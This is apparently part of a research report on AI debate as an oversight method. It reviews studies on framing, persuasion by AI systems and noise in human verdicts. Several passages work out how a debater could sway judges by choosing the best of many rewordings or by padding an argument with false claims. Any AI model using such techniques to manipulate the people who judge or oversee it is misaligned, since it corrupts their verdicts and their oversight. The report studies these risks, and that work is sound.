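O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed 30 meta-analyses. Each was about one choice that a writer faces, such as whether to tell a story or ask a rhetorical question. Together they cover 1,149 studies with 280,591 participants. The studies compared two versions of a message and measured the difference in people's beliefs, attitudes, intentions or behaviour. O'Keefe and Hoeken express this difference as a correlation, *r*, which is zero when both versions persuade equally well. The median of the 30 averages was 0.10, which psychologists usually call small. Some of the choices were:

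| Choice | Average *r* | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of acting instead of costs of not acting | 0.02 | −0.15 to 0.18 |
| Intense instead of mild language | 0.02 | −0.20 to 0.23 |
| Rhetorical questions instead of statements | 0.06 | −0.10 to 0.22 |
| Metaphors instead of literal language | 0.07 | −0.12 to 0.25 |
| Strong instead of weak arguments | 0.19 | −0.08 to 0.44 |
| More instead of less evidence | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.40 |

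The averages fit the view that wording matters little. The first four choices mainly affect how a message presents its case, and their average effects are much smaller than those of stronger arguments and more evidence.

Even when the average effect is small, the effect in a particular study may be much larger. A 95% prediction interval is the range in which the effect should fall in 95% of similar new studies, whereas a confidence interval shows only how precisely researchers know the average. For the choice between describing benefits and describing costs, 165 results from 50,780 people gave a confidence interval of −0.003 to 0.035 and a prediction interval of −0.15 to 0.18. Describing the benefits might therefore noticeably help one leaflet and hurt another. For 28 of the 30 choices, the prediction interval included effects in both directions. The two exceptions were the amount of evidence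 and a sales technique that briefly confuses the listener before presenting the offer in a favourable light.

Knowing more about the message or the audience did little to help predict which version would work better. O'Keefe and Hoeken repeated the analysis under 93 single conditions, such as printed messages only, and 214 pairs of conditions. At least 97% of the prediction intervals still included effects in both directions. They advise writers to choose the version that does better on average, but not to count on it doing better in a given case.

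Even an *r* of 0.10 could matter in a debate. If judges are about evenly divided between two sides, that correlation corresponds to a shift of 10 percentage points in verdicts, for example from 45% to 55%. The average *r* of 0.02 for intense language would correspond to a shift of only about 2 points.

### Political advertisements

Experiments on political advertising provide better evidence that different messages have similar effects. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 American presidential campaign on 34,000 people. Each week for 29 weeks, they randomly assigned people to watch campaign advertisements or one for car insurance. On average, a campaign advertisement moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points in the intended direction, which was not statistically significant. The effects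 had a standard deviation of 2 points across experiments, no more variation than chance could explain. Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones, and Democrats responded much like Republicans.

Coppock and colleagues found little evidence for the common theory that small average effects in persuasion research conceal large effects in opposite directions. However, most of their experiments had only 1,000 participants, too few to measure the differences between advertisements precisely.

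Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analysed 617 advertisements that 51 campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people through the company Swayable. They had the complete archive, so publication bias could not distort the results. The average effect on vote choice was 2.3 points in 2018, 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* gives the standard deviations of the true effects, with chance variation removed, as 1.4, 0.5 and 0.3 points respectively.

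These averages compare seeing an advertisement with not seeing one. The more relevant comparison for edits is between one advertisement and another, and that difference depends on the standard deviation of the effects. If the effects follow a normal distribution, two advertisements picked at random differ by about 1.6 points on average in the 2018 data and by about 0.3 points in the 2020 presidential data. Those two advertisements may have different speakers, facts and emotional tones, so the effects of two versions that differ by one synonym should be even closer.

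However, debate judges may be easier to persuade than these voters. Most Americans had firm opinions about the presidential candidates before they saw the advertisements, but a judge may know nothing about the bridge except what the debaters write.

### Types of political argument

The same type of argument can be strong on one issue and weak on another. For *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, Blumenau and Lauderdale (2021) wrote 336 short arguments about 12 British policy issues, many of them adapted from speeches in parliament. Each side of each issue had one argument of each of 14 types, such as an appeal to experts or a comparison with another country. In 13,268 comparisons, 3,317 people judged which of two arguments about the same issue was more persuasive.

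Appeals to experts were the most persuasive type of argument on average, and personal attacks and metaphors were the least. The differences among the other types were modest, and arguments of the same type varied much more in persuasiveness than the averages for each type did. For example, comparisons with other countries were among the most persuasive arguments for nationalising the railways and among the least persuasive for closing large shops on Boxing Day.

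Blumenau and Lauderdale also measured seven other features of each text, including its length, readability and emotional tone. Only length had a clear effect, with longer arguments seeming more persuasive. That readability had no clear effect supports the view that style matters little. Because people may rate an argument as persuasive without changing their minds, they ran a second experiment. The ratings strongly predicted how much each argument changed other people's opinions, and these changes also varied a lot between issues.

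Comparing different arguments of the same type does not isolate the effect of wording, because their content differs too. For example, two arguments that both draw on other countries' experience may cite different countries and results. Some of the variation that makes persuasion hard to predict may therefore reflect how good the arguments are.

### What makes AI systems persuasive

Studies of AI persuasion also suggest that content matters more than style. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers told the model which position to argue for and randomly assigned it one of eight persuasion strategies. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

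Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, while models told to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. The next-best strategy was only 1.4 points better than the simple instruction, and some well-known techniques were worse than the simple instruction, including moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1 point.

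The number of factual claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the conditions the researchers tested. This does not prove that extra claims caused the extra persuasion, because the researchers did not vary the number of claims by itself.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, came closer to such a test in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. In a follow-up, the researchers coached the debaters and limited some of the AI systems to messages of human length and speed. The limits cut those systems' factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and their advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Because length, speed and the number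 of claims all changed together, the experiment cannot fully separate their effects.

Style explained little about how persuasive these conversations were. People who relied mainly on stories, values or questions were no more persuasive than those who relied mainly on facts. The AI systems used fewer hedges and emphatic words than people did, but adjusting for these differences did not reduce the AI systems' advantage. Individual skill also mattered little. The 56 elite debaters each used their own words, yet the statistical model showed no detectable differences in their average persuasiveness.

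People who respond more to content than to style may still judge the content poorly. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. A debater could exploit this by adding false claims, although that is a much larger edit than a rewording. The participants also heard only one side and mostly gave opinions about policy, so the results may not apply to a judge who reads a debate about a question of fact.

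### Why a small average can be misleading

Suppose a debater could reword a speech in many ways, and that the rewordings shift verdicts toward the debater by an average of 1 percentage point compared with the original, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the effects follow a normal distribution, about 42% of the rewordings hurt the debater, while 21% help by more than 5 points. The average size of the effect, ignoring direction, is about 4 points, but a researcher who reported only the mean would report 1 point.

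These numbers are invented, but the spread in O'Keefe and Hoeken's data may be even wider. For evenly divided judges, their results for benefits and costs correspond to a mean of about 1.6 points and a standard deviation of about 8. Part of that spread comes from differences between audiences and topics, since each study typically tested only one pair of messages. A debater can exploit only the part that comes from the text, because they cannot choose the judge or the topic.

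The spread of effects was itself small in the advertising experiments, so the conclusion that messages have similar effects is much safer there. Nobody has measured the mean or the spread for synonyms in debates.

### Choosing the best of 20 versions

A debater who knows how each version will affect the judge can use the best one. If the mean effect is μ and the standard deviation is σ, then

expected effect of the best of *n* versions = μ + *m* × σ

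where *m* is the average value of the largest of *n* random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For 20 versions *m* is about 1.87, so the best version in the example has an expected effect of 1 + 1.87 × 5, or about 10.3 points. Searching through 20 versions has turned an average effect of 1 point into an advantage of about 10. The returns then diminish, and the best of 100 versions would give about 13.5 points.

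In practice the debater has to guess each version's effect. If the guesses have a correlation of *c* with the true effects, the expected effect is μ + *c* × *m* × σ. It falls to 5.7 points with *c* = 0.5 and to 1 point with *c* = 0. If the debater tests the versions on a few judges instead, the top-scoring version's measured effect will usually overstate its true effect, because its score was probably due partly to luck.

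The same formula shows what a perfectly informed campaign could gain by choosing the best of 20 advertisements:

| Versions | Average effect | Standard deviation | Best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented rewordings | 1.0 points | 5.0 points | 10.3 points |
| Coppock and colleagues, 2016 presidential race | 0.7 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| Hewitt and colleagues, 2018 races | 2.3 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| Hewitt and colleagues, 2020 races below the presidency | 1.2 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
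| Hewitt and colleagues, 2020 presidential race | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.4 |

The figure for 2016 is the least certain, because the differences in that study may be largely due to chance.

People find it hard to guess which version will work. Hewitt and colleagues rated each advertisement on features such as its tone, speaker and use of facts, and the features that predicted success changed from one election to the next. But campaigns can test advertisements instead of guessing, and in their simulations of Senate campaigns, it was worth spending about 10% to 13% of the media budget on experiments to find the better ones. Training a debater also involves a great deal of testing, since the result of every debate is evidence of which speeches win.

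In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be, then used it to pick the highest-scoring of 12 or 20 candidate replies at every turn. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of two open-weight models, but only 0.6 points on average for leading commercial models, perhaps because their candidate replies were more alike.

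With the open-weight models, the chosen replies added only about one factual claim per conversation. The study's comparison of strategies suggests that an extra claim adds about 0.3 points, so most of the 2.3 points may have come from something other than the number of claims. The candidate replies differed in content as well as wording, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of rewording.

So wording can matter little on average and still give a large advantage to a debater who can choose among wordings. If rewordings vary in effect as little as the 2020 presidential advertisements did, the best of 20 beats an average one by about 0.6 points, and the limit on the change in the conclusion, *K* × δ, is about 3 when *K* = 5. If they vary as much as in the invented example, the gain is about 9 points and the limit is about 47.

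## The view that a reworded statement gives different information

A judge who reacts to wording is not necessarily making a mistake, because people seldom choose their words at random and a listener can learn something from the choice. For example, the pleasant associations of a positive word may not fully explain attribute framing. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an alternative, in which shoppers who read "75% lean" infer that ground beef is usually less lean than this, and those who read "25% fat" infer that it is usually less fatty.

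Psychologists use the term information leakage for what a speaker's choice between logically equivalent wordings tells the listener about the facts or the speaker's view. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, distinguish logical equivalence from information equivalence. Two statements are logically equivalent if neither can be true without the other. They are information equivalent if the listener also learns nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. On this view, responding differently to two statements is irrational only if they are information equivalent.

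### Half full and half empty

In 2003 Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson asked people to describe a glass with water up to the halfway mark. People were more likely to call it "half empty" if it had started full. Honda, Shirasuna and colleagues (2018), in *Do People Explicitly Make a Frame Choice Based on the Reference Point?*, repeated the experiment with 200 Japanese adults. When the glass had started empty, 40% chose "half full", compared with 21% when it had started full.

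Speakers may not know why they choose one description. Only 47% of the participants whose choice fitted the pattern mentioned the earlier water level as a reason. In a second experiment, Honda and colleagues did not mention an earlier level but first showed a picture of a nearly empty or nearly full glass. The picture still affected the choice (52% against 33% for "half full"), but nobody gave it as a reason.

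Listeners pick up on the pattern. McKenzie and Nelson found that people who read that a glass was "half empty" tended to infer that it had been full. Sher and McKenzie tested this without revealing the purpose. They gave each participant a full cup and an empty cup, and asked them to pour some water from one to the other and place either "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup" on the table. Both cups now held the same amount, but people were more likely to choose the cup that had been full when asked for a half-empty one.

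### How far a rational listener should move

Suppose a speaker is more likely to use wording A when some fact *C* is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule then implies that *C* is more probable after the listener hears A than after the listener hears the alternative, B. The Japanese results show how large the difference can be. If the glass was equally likely to have started empty or full, then

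P(started empty, given "half full") = 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.21) ≈ 66%

P(started empty, given "half empty") = 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.79) ≈ 43%

A perfectly rational listener would therefore give answers more than 20 points apart after hearing two logically equivalent statements. "Half full" moves the listener further from 50% because most of these speakers said "half empty" whatever had happened, so the listener learns less from that phrase.

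The difference can be much larger. In *Framing effects and rationality*, Sher and McKenzie describe an experiment in which people rolled a die six times and reported the result. The die, which the researchers had secretly weighted, had either one black side and five white ones or the reverse. When black and white each came up three times, 83% of people reported the number of black rolls if black was the rarer colour on the die, but 36% did if black was the more common colour. By the same calculation, a listener should be about 70% sure that black was the rarer colour after a report about black, and 21% sure after a report about white. That gap is about as large as the shift in the original disease problem.

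The wording of a conditional statement can leak information too. "If the deck sags, a girder is cracked" is logically equivalent to "if no girder is cracked, the deck does not sag". People tend to state such hypotheses in terms of rare events, and readers tend to treat a case that matches the events in the statement as the strongest evidence for it. This makes sense, because a cracked girder under a sagging deck is better evidence than one more sound girder under a level deck. In the experiments that Sher and McKenzie review, the wording effect almost disappeared when people had concrete examples and a reminder of which events were rare.

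### Whether the inference causes the framing effect

A speaker's wording can also reveal their opinion. In a 1989 study, people gave a research team a larger budget when told that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when told that 20 had failed. Sher and McKenzie had participants read that such a team was either brilliant or incompetent, then describe it to a manager. The team's record was the same either way, but participants were much more likely to give the number of successes for the brilliant team. So a manager who takes "30 successes" as a mild recommendation would often be right.

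People might draw such inferences and still be swayed by the pleasant word, so none of this proves that the inferences cause framing effects. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) describe a 2017 experiment that separated the effect of the inference from that of the wording. One group rated a basketball player more highly after reading that he "made 40%" of his shots than after reading that he "missed 60%". A second group read one of these descriptions and estimated how a typical player performs, and those who read "made" tended to give lower estimates. A third group read both halves of the player's record, together with an estimate from someone in the second group. They tended to rate the player more highly when the estimate came from someone who had read "made", much as the first group had, even though they had all read the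 same description of him.

In another experiment, people who knew a lot about basketball showed a much smaller effect, presumably because they already knew what was typical. But the wording of a medical problem affected them as much as it affected anyone else. This is good evidence that inference explains much of attribute framing.

The case is weaker for risky choices such as the disease problem, where the same wording applies to both options and so does not obviously recommend either. Sher and McKenzie gave people complete descriptions of the two programmes and asked them to describe each to a committee. Of those who preferred the certain option, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. But people tended to describe the gamble in mixed terms whichever option they preferred, so the result does not show what a listener should infer when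 a speaker describes both programmes in terms of deaths. McKenzie and colleagues accept that the role of leakage in these problems is not well established.

### Whether "200" means "at least 200"

David Mandel proposed a different explanation in 2014. If "200 people will be saved" means that at least 200 will be saved, the certain option may save more people than the gamble does on average. If "400 people will die" means that at least 400 will die, the certain option may save fewer. Someone who chooses the certain option under the first wording and the gamble under the second is then choosing the better option each time.

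Mandel reported that the framing effect disappeared when the descriptions said "exactly 200" and "exactly 400". In another experiment, people answered a similar problem about 600 people in a war-torn region and then said how they had understood the number in the certain option. Of these people, 64% read it as "at least", 30% as "exactly" and 6% as "at most". The framing effect appeared among those who read it as "at least" but not among those who read it as "exactly". However, people gave their interpretation after choosing, so some may have picked the interpretation that justified their choice.

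The research blog Data Colada repeated the test and did not reproduce the result with "exactly". The framing effect appeared both with and without the word. McKenzie and colleagues, who also defend framing effects as reasonable, add that the "at least" reading is implausible for gambles with money, which show similar effects.

Reading the numbers as "at least" is unlikely to explain the 10-point shift that remained in DeKay's experiment with complete descriptions. If there are only 600 people and a description says that 200 will be saved and 400 will die, neither number can mean "at least".

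### Bermúdez's case for rational framing effects

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that it can be rational to respond differently to two descriptions of the same thing, even for someone who knows that they refer to the same thing. Macbeth would rather do his duty to the king than murder him, but would rather bravely take the throne than do his duty, although he knows that taking the throne and murdering the king are the same act. For Bermúdez, each description draws attention to different reasons, and a person with conflicting values may need to consider a decision under several descriptions. Someone who asks "what is best for us?" instead of "what is best for me?" may likewise find a reason to cooperate.

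McKenzie and colleagues also argue that when a person's preferences are incomplete, so that they don't determine which of two options is better, wording can affect which one the person chooses without making either choice an error. For example, a person may value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20 without having an exact price in mind.

The journal that published Bermúdez's 2022 article also published 27 commentaries, which disagreed with it on several grounds. Mandel (2022, *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*) found the case unconvincing and objected that it barely addresses whether the descriptions in framing experiments are equivalent. Żuradzki (2022, *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons*) thought Bermúdez had conceded too much, because people may have good reasons, including moral ones, for changing their judgments even in some of the classic experiments.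 Another commentary pointed out that circumstances often limit which frames people can choose. This last objection matters most for debate, where the debaters do most of the framing, because a judge may be reasoning well when looking at a question from several angles but not when seeing only the angle a debater has picked.

The argument from conflicting values also applies better to decisions than to facts. A judge who wavers over whether to close the bridge might have this excuse, since safety and the town's supply route both matter. But the question of whether the bridge can carry 40-tonne lorries has a right answer, even if the judge's values are vague.

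### Do people regret their inconsistency?

Kahneman wrote that people who show framing effects wish they could avoid them. McKenzie and colleagues tested this by having people rate beef described as "85% lean" and beef described as "15% fat", one after the other. The two ratings differed for 45% of participants. The researchers then put the descriptions side by side and explained that only the wording differed, but just 15% of participants changed a rating. On average, those who had shown the effect thought it slightly reasonable to rate the two differently.

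The disease problem gave a similar result. Among people who passed a comprehension test, 71% chose the certain option when they read about lives saved and 55% when they read about deaths. About 20% chose the certain option only in the lives-saved version, and they tended to defend answering the two versions differently. Arguments for and against treating the versions alike barely changed people's opinions. Telling judges to ignore wording may therefore not persuade them that they should.

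### When the speaker wants to win

All these inferences depend on how speakers normally choose their words. A friend who calls beef "25% fat" probably thinks it is fatty. But a debater chooses whichever description helps to win, and untrained people do something similar. In a study by Sher and McKenzie, participants who were told to argue for a particular programme in the disease problem were more likely to use the "saved" wording for the certain option than for the gamble.

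Suppose 3% of a bridge's welds are defective, and a judge thinks this figure is equally likely to be normal or unusually high. Independent inspectors write "3% are defective" 60% of the time when the figure is high and 30% of the time when it is normal. Otherwise they write "97% are sound". A judge who reads "97% are sound" in an inspector's report should lower the probability that the figure is high from 50% to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.70), or about 36%.

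Suppose the sentence comes from a debater who would have written it in either case. The judge learns nothing from the wording, so the probability should stay at 50%. A judge who trusts the debater's wording as much as an inspector's, out of a habit that works well in ordinary conversation, is 14 points too optimistic.

Leong (2020), in *The Role of Implicit Information in Choice Architecture*, tested whether people can drop this habit. In one experiment, 439 students rated the basketball player. Some read that a colleague had chosen the description and others that a computer had picked it at random. The framing effect was not significantly smaller when the computer had picked it. In another experiment, a friend could read only the "lean" or only the "fat" figure on a package of beef because the label was torn, and this made no significant difference either. Leong suggests that the inference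 is fast and largely unconscious, so people cannot easily correct it with what they know about the speaker.

A game produced the opposite result. In each of 73 pairs, a speaker saw two cups and described one of them by how full or how empty it was. The listener saw only the description and guessed whether that cup was fuller or emptier than the other. For 16 rounds both players scored when the guess was right, and for the next 16 the speaker scored only when the guess was wrong.

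| | Shared interests | Opposed interests |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker used "full" when the cup was the fuller one | 76% | 58% |
| Speaker used "full" when the cup was the emptier one | 27% | 60% |
| Listener guessed "fuller" after "full" | 76% | 51% |
| Listener guessed "fuller" after "empty" | 33% | 50% |
| Correct guesses | 78% | 54% |

Once speakers' and listeners' interests conflicted, speakers stopped giving useful hints and listeners stopped relying on them. So people can learn to disregard a strategic speaker's wording, but this was easier in the game than it would be in a debate, because listeners knew that the speaker wanted them to be wrong and found out after every round whether they were. A debate judge doesn't know which debater wants the right verdict and which wants the wrong one, and often never learns whether the verdict was right.

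A debater's opponent can help by supplying the missing comparison. If the judge learns that 3% is normal for a bridge of this age, the judge has nothing left to infer from the wording "97% are sound", just as the basketball experts had little to learn from "made" or "missed".

### What still counts as a bias

Even on this view, judges make a mistake if they let the wording influence them when they already know what is normal, or when they know that the speaker chose the wording at random or strategically. They are also mistaken if they change their judgment more than the speaker's choice of wording justifies. McKenzie and colleagues accept that choices that are each reasonable can combine badly, as in Tversky and Kahneman's paired bets, where most people chose a combination that was worse in every respect than another available combination.

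The defence also requires the wording to be connected to the facts. The hedge "probably" may well be, but it is hard to think of anything about a bridge that would lead an honest speaker to write "detected" instead of "found". If that edit changed a verdict, information leakage would not justify the change.

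## The view that much of the variation is noise

A judge who calls a bridge safe after reading an argument with the word "found", and unsafe after reading the same argument with "detected", might also have changed their verdict after rereading the original, so the new word may not be the cause. Likewise, 45% of McKenzie and colleagues' participants rated "85% lean" and "15% fat" beef differently, but we can't tell how much of this was due to the wording without knowing how many would have rated "85% lean" beef differently if asked twice.

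People often disagree with their own earlier judgments, so the number of verdicts that change after an edit overstates the edit's effect. According to *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise*, inconsistency typically limits the quality of human judgment more than cognitive bias does.

### Occasion noise and lasting differences

For Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, the word means unwanted variation in judgments that ought to be identical. Some of it comes from lasting differences between judges, and some arises within a single judge:

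- Level noise: some judges are more lenient than others across all cases.
- Stable pattern noise: judges respond differently to particular kinds of case. In Sunstein's example, from The Regulatory Review's *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023), one official is reluctant to grant benefits for depression or anxiety but not for chronic pain, and another is the opposite.
- Occasion noise: the same judge decides the same case differently at different times. An example in strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* is a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

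Only occasion noise can change a judge's verdict on an unchanged argument. It therefore produces baseline noise, the rate at which verdicts flip when the same judge reads the same text twice. To measure occasion noise, researchers need at least two judgments of the same case by the same person. *Why do reviewers disagree?*, an analysis of 134,000 reviews of grant applications, attributes most disagreement to how particular reviewers responded to particular applications, rather than to some reviewers being harsher than others. But if each person reviews an application only once, researchers can't tell whether that response was a lasting opinion or a passing one.

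### How often people repeat their own verdicts

The closest evidence on debate judges comes from other tasks in which people judged the same thing twice. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, had 72 examiners compare 25 pairs of prints that they had already compared about seven months earlier, without telling them that the pairs were repeats. Examiners could decide that the prints matched, that they came from different fingers, or that the evidence was inconclusive. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people to rate on a seven-point scale whether someone should sacrifice one life to save five in each of six moral dilemmas, and to rate the same dilemmas again about a week later.

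A debate judge's choice between two sides is more like a conjoint survey, in which people choose between two options that differ in several ways, such as two candidates with different policies and experience. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) repeated eight published conjoint studies with 3,289 Americans. After five choices, each person saw the first pair again with left and right swapped.

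Human feedback for AI systems usually consists of ratings of text. In *Consistency is Key* (2023), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues had 16 people label 200 texts, for example as offensive or not, and label them again two weeks later. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart.

| Judgment | Time between readings | Verdicts that changed | Range |
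|---|---|---|---|
| Two fingerprints match (Ulery and colleagues) | about 7 months | 11% | 8% to 15% (95% confidence interval) |
| Moral rating, crossing the midpoint (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong) | 6 to 8 days | 14% | 8% to 20% across dilemmas |
| Conjoint choice (Clayton and colleagues) | a few moments | 23% | 19% to 27% across studies |
| Label for a text (Abercrombie and colleagues) | 2 weeks | 26% | 18.5% to 32.5% across people |
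| Preferred chatbot answer (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | 3 days | 32% | 23% to 43% (95% confidence interval) |

The two confidence intervals treat every decision as independent, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

Not all of these changes are complete reversals. Most of the examiners' changes were to or from "inconclusive". In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons*, 65 examiners repeated the same conclusion in 68% of 620 cases and came within one category of it in 92%, while only 1% of the pairs were direct opposites. Similarly, 49% of the moral ratings changed, but only 14% crossed the midpoint. This makes the 45% for beef less striking, although those people gave their two ratings one after the other and had less time to change their minds.

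Some tasks are less noisy than others. Abercrombie and colleagues chose texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so their figure is probably higher than for ordinary texts. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people who rated pairs of AI answers a second time changed their ratings by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale, even when the order of the answers was reversed.

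Slow changes of opinion cannot explain most of the inconsistency. The conjoint choices changed within minutes, and none of the 9,472 people in Clayton and colleagues' surveys reported noticing that a question had come up twice. When fingerprint examiners judged again whether a print was clear enough to identify someone, they made the same decision 92.2% of the time after a typical gap of a week and 89.7% after seven months. People also don't seem to be reasoning their way to a new view, since fewer than a fifth of the changed moral ratings came from participants who said they had changed their minds after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it.

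Judgments that involve many considerations may be noisier than simple ones, which would be a problem for debate, where a judge has a lot to weigh. In another of Clayton and colleagues' surveys, people repeated 79.5% of their conjoint choices a week later, compared with 86.7% to 97.4% of their answers to ordinary questions about party and policy. However, within conjoint surveys, longer and more complicated descriptions did not make people noticeably less consistent.

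Researchers who collect human ratings of text seldom check whether annotators give the same answer when they rate the same item again. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found only 56 that reported this.

### Why close cases flip most

Suppose a judge favours one side with probability *p* on each reading, and the readings are independent. The verdict changes if the judge favours that side first and not the second time, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*), or the other way round, which has the same probability. So

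flip rate = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

A judge with no leaning (*p* = 0.5) flips 50% of the time. A judge who leans clearly toward one side (*p* = 0.7) still flips 42% of the time, and one with *p* = 0.9 flips 18% of the time.

The evidence fits this pattern. Examiners repeated 92% of their matches on comparisons they had rated easy or moderate, and 69% on those they had rated difficult. People who had thought one chatbot answer "much better" preferred it again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for "slightly better". Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeatedly asked 404 people which of two patients should receive a kidney. Depending on the pair, 6% to 20% of answers differed from the person's own usual choice, more often when the patients' advantages were more evenly balanced. By the formula, those figures correspond to flip rates of roughly 11% to 32%.

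People also have some sense of which of their verdicts are unreliable. In *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, people judging voices gave the same answer to a repeated recording 66% of the time for honesty and 70% for certainty. They were less confident in the answers they changed. Asking debate judges how sure they are might therefore help identify the verdicts most likely to change.

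We can't infer from the split between judges how often they flip. If 60 of 100 judges call the bridge safe, all 100 may have a 0.6 probability (*p*) of calling it safe, in which case 48% would flip on rereading. Or 60 may be certain that it is safe and 40 certain that it is not, in which case nobody would flip.

Now suppose that an edit changes the probability from *p* to *q*. The flip rate between the two versions is

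*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)

If a judge has a 0.70 probability of accepting an argument on each independent reading, two readings of the same text will produce different verdicts 42% of the time. An edit that lowers the probability to 0.65 raises this flip rate only to 44%. Researchers therefore need a control group that rereads the unchanged argument. Even then, subtracting one flip rate from the other does not give the edit's effect. An edit that raises the probability from 0.70 to 0.80 lowers the flip rate to 38%, because the judge accepts the edited argument more consistently. If the original probability is 0.5, the flip rate stays at 50% however strongly the edit affects the judge.

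The direction of the changes is more informative, because noise alone should move about as many judges toward a side as away from it. In McKenzie and colleagues' test of the disease problem, about 20% of people chose the certain option only under the lives-saved wording, and the verdict shift of 16 points implies that only about 4% did the reverse. Noise can account for a large flip rate, but not for a verdict shift as big as the 24 points that DeKay found with standard descriptions.

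### Non-attitudes and measurement error

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people were asked the same political questions months or more apart, their answers on several issues were only weakly related. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the answers looked nearly random, which suggested that many people had no stable opinion to report. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant.

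Christopher Achen, another political scientist, replied in 1975 that much of the instability was measurement error. Someone can hold a steady opinion and still answer a vague question differently on two occasions. If opinions never change but random error makes up 34% of the variation in answers, answers from two occasions will correlate at 0.66. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found this correlation for moral ratings (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.72), and they accept that measurement error may be part of the explanation.

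Non-attitudes or measurement error could each produce the 23% flip rate in the conjoint surveys. If it is all due to non-attitudes, 46% of people might be choosing at random while the rest never change their answers. If it is all due to measurement error, everyone might have a fixed preference but report the opposite about 13% of the time. Clayton and colleagues assume something like the second explanation.

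There is evidence for both. Abercrombie and colleagues' annotators were all about equally consistent, which does not suggest a sharp division between people with opinions and people without. But Converse's argument also allows for someone who has a firm view on one question and none on the next. When participants in the moral study had crossed the midpoint on a dilemma once, their odds of crossing it again a week later were about five times as high, after adjusting for differences between people and between dilemmas. We would expect this if people had no real opinion on certain dilemmas, but also if their opinions were so nearly balanced that a small error could change the answer.

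For debate, the difference determines whether developers can do anything about the noise. If a judge understood the argument about the bridge but misread one sentence, a clearer question or a second reading may recover the judge's real view, but a judge who did not understand the argument at all has no view to recover. Ghafouri and colleagues think that people probably do have stable preferences when one AI answer is clearly better than another, and that non-attitudes are a bigger problem for abstract or unfamiliar questions. Debate is meant for unfamiliar questions, although it tries to reduce them to something a judge can understand.

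### What averaging removes

Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random mistakes to cancel out during training. This happens if the mistakes of different judges are independent and have no overall direction. If the judges state probabilities, the random error in their average falls in proportion to the square root of the number of judges, so averaging 100 judges reduces it to a tenth of a single judge's.

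Averaging judgments does not remove an error that all the judges share. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, compare bias to a team of shooters whose shots all land to the same side of the target. More shots would locate the team's average more precisely but would not bring it closer to the bull's-eye.

Suppose a reassuring phrase raises every judge's probability that the bridge is safe by 3 points, and each judge also makes a random error with a standard deviation of 20 points. With *n* judges, the expected squared error of the average is 3² + 20²/*n*.

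| Judges | Random error in the average | Shared error | Share of squared error due to the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 3 points | 2% |
| 100 | 2 points | 3 points | 69% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 points | 3 points | over 99% |

So noise can matter far more than wording for a single verdict and far less for a training run that uses thousands of them.

Averaging repeated judgments from the same judge reduces only occasion noise, while averaging judgments from different judges also reduces level and pattern noise. When fingerprint examiners had wrongly decided that two prints came from different fingers, they avoided repeating the mistake 70% of the time in the retest. Ulery and colleagues estimate that a different examiner would have avoided it 81% of the time. But the remaining 19% chance of error is about twice the examiners' usual rate for this mistake, which suggests that some pairs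 of prints mislead examiners in general.

With a choice between two sides, random mistakes do not cancel out completely even in a very large group. If each judge reports the wrong side with probability τ,

observed share = τ + (1 − 2τ) × true share

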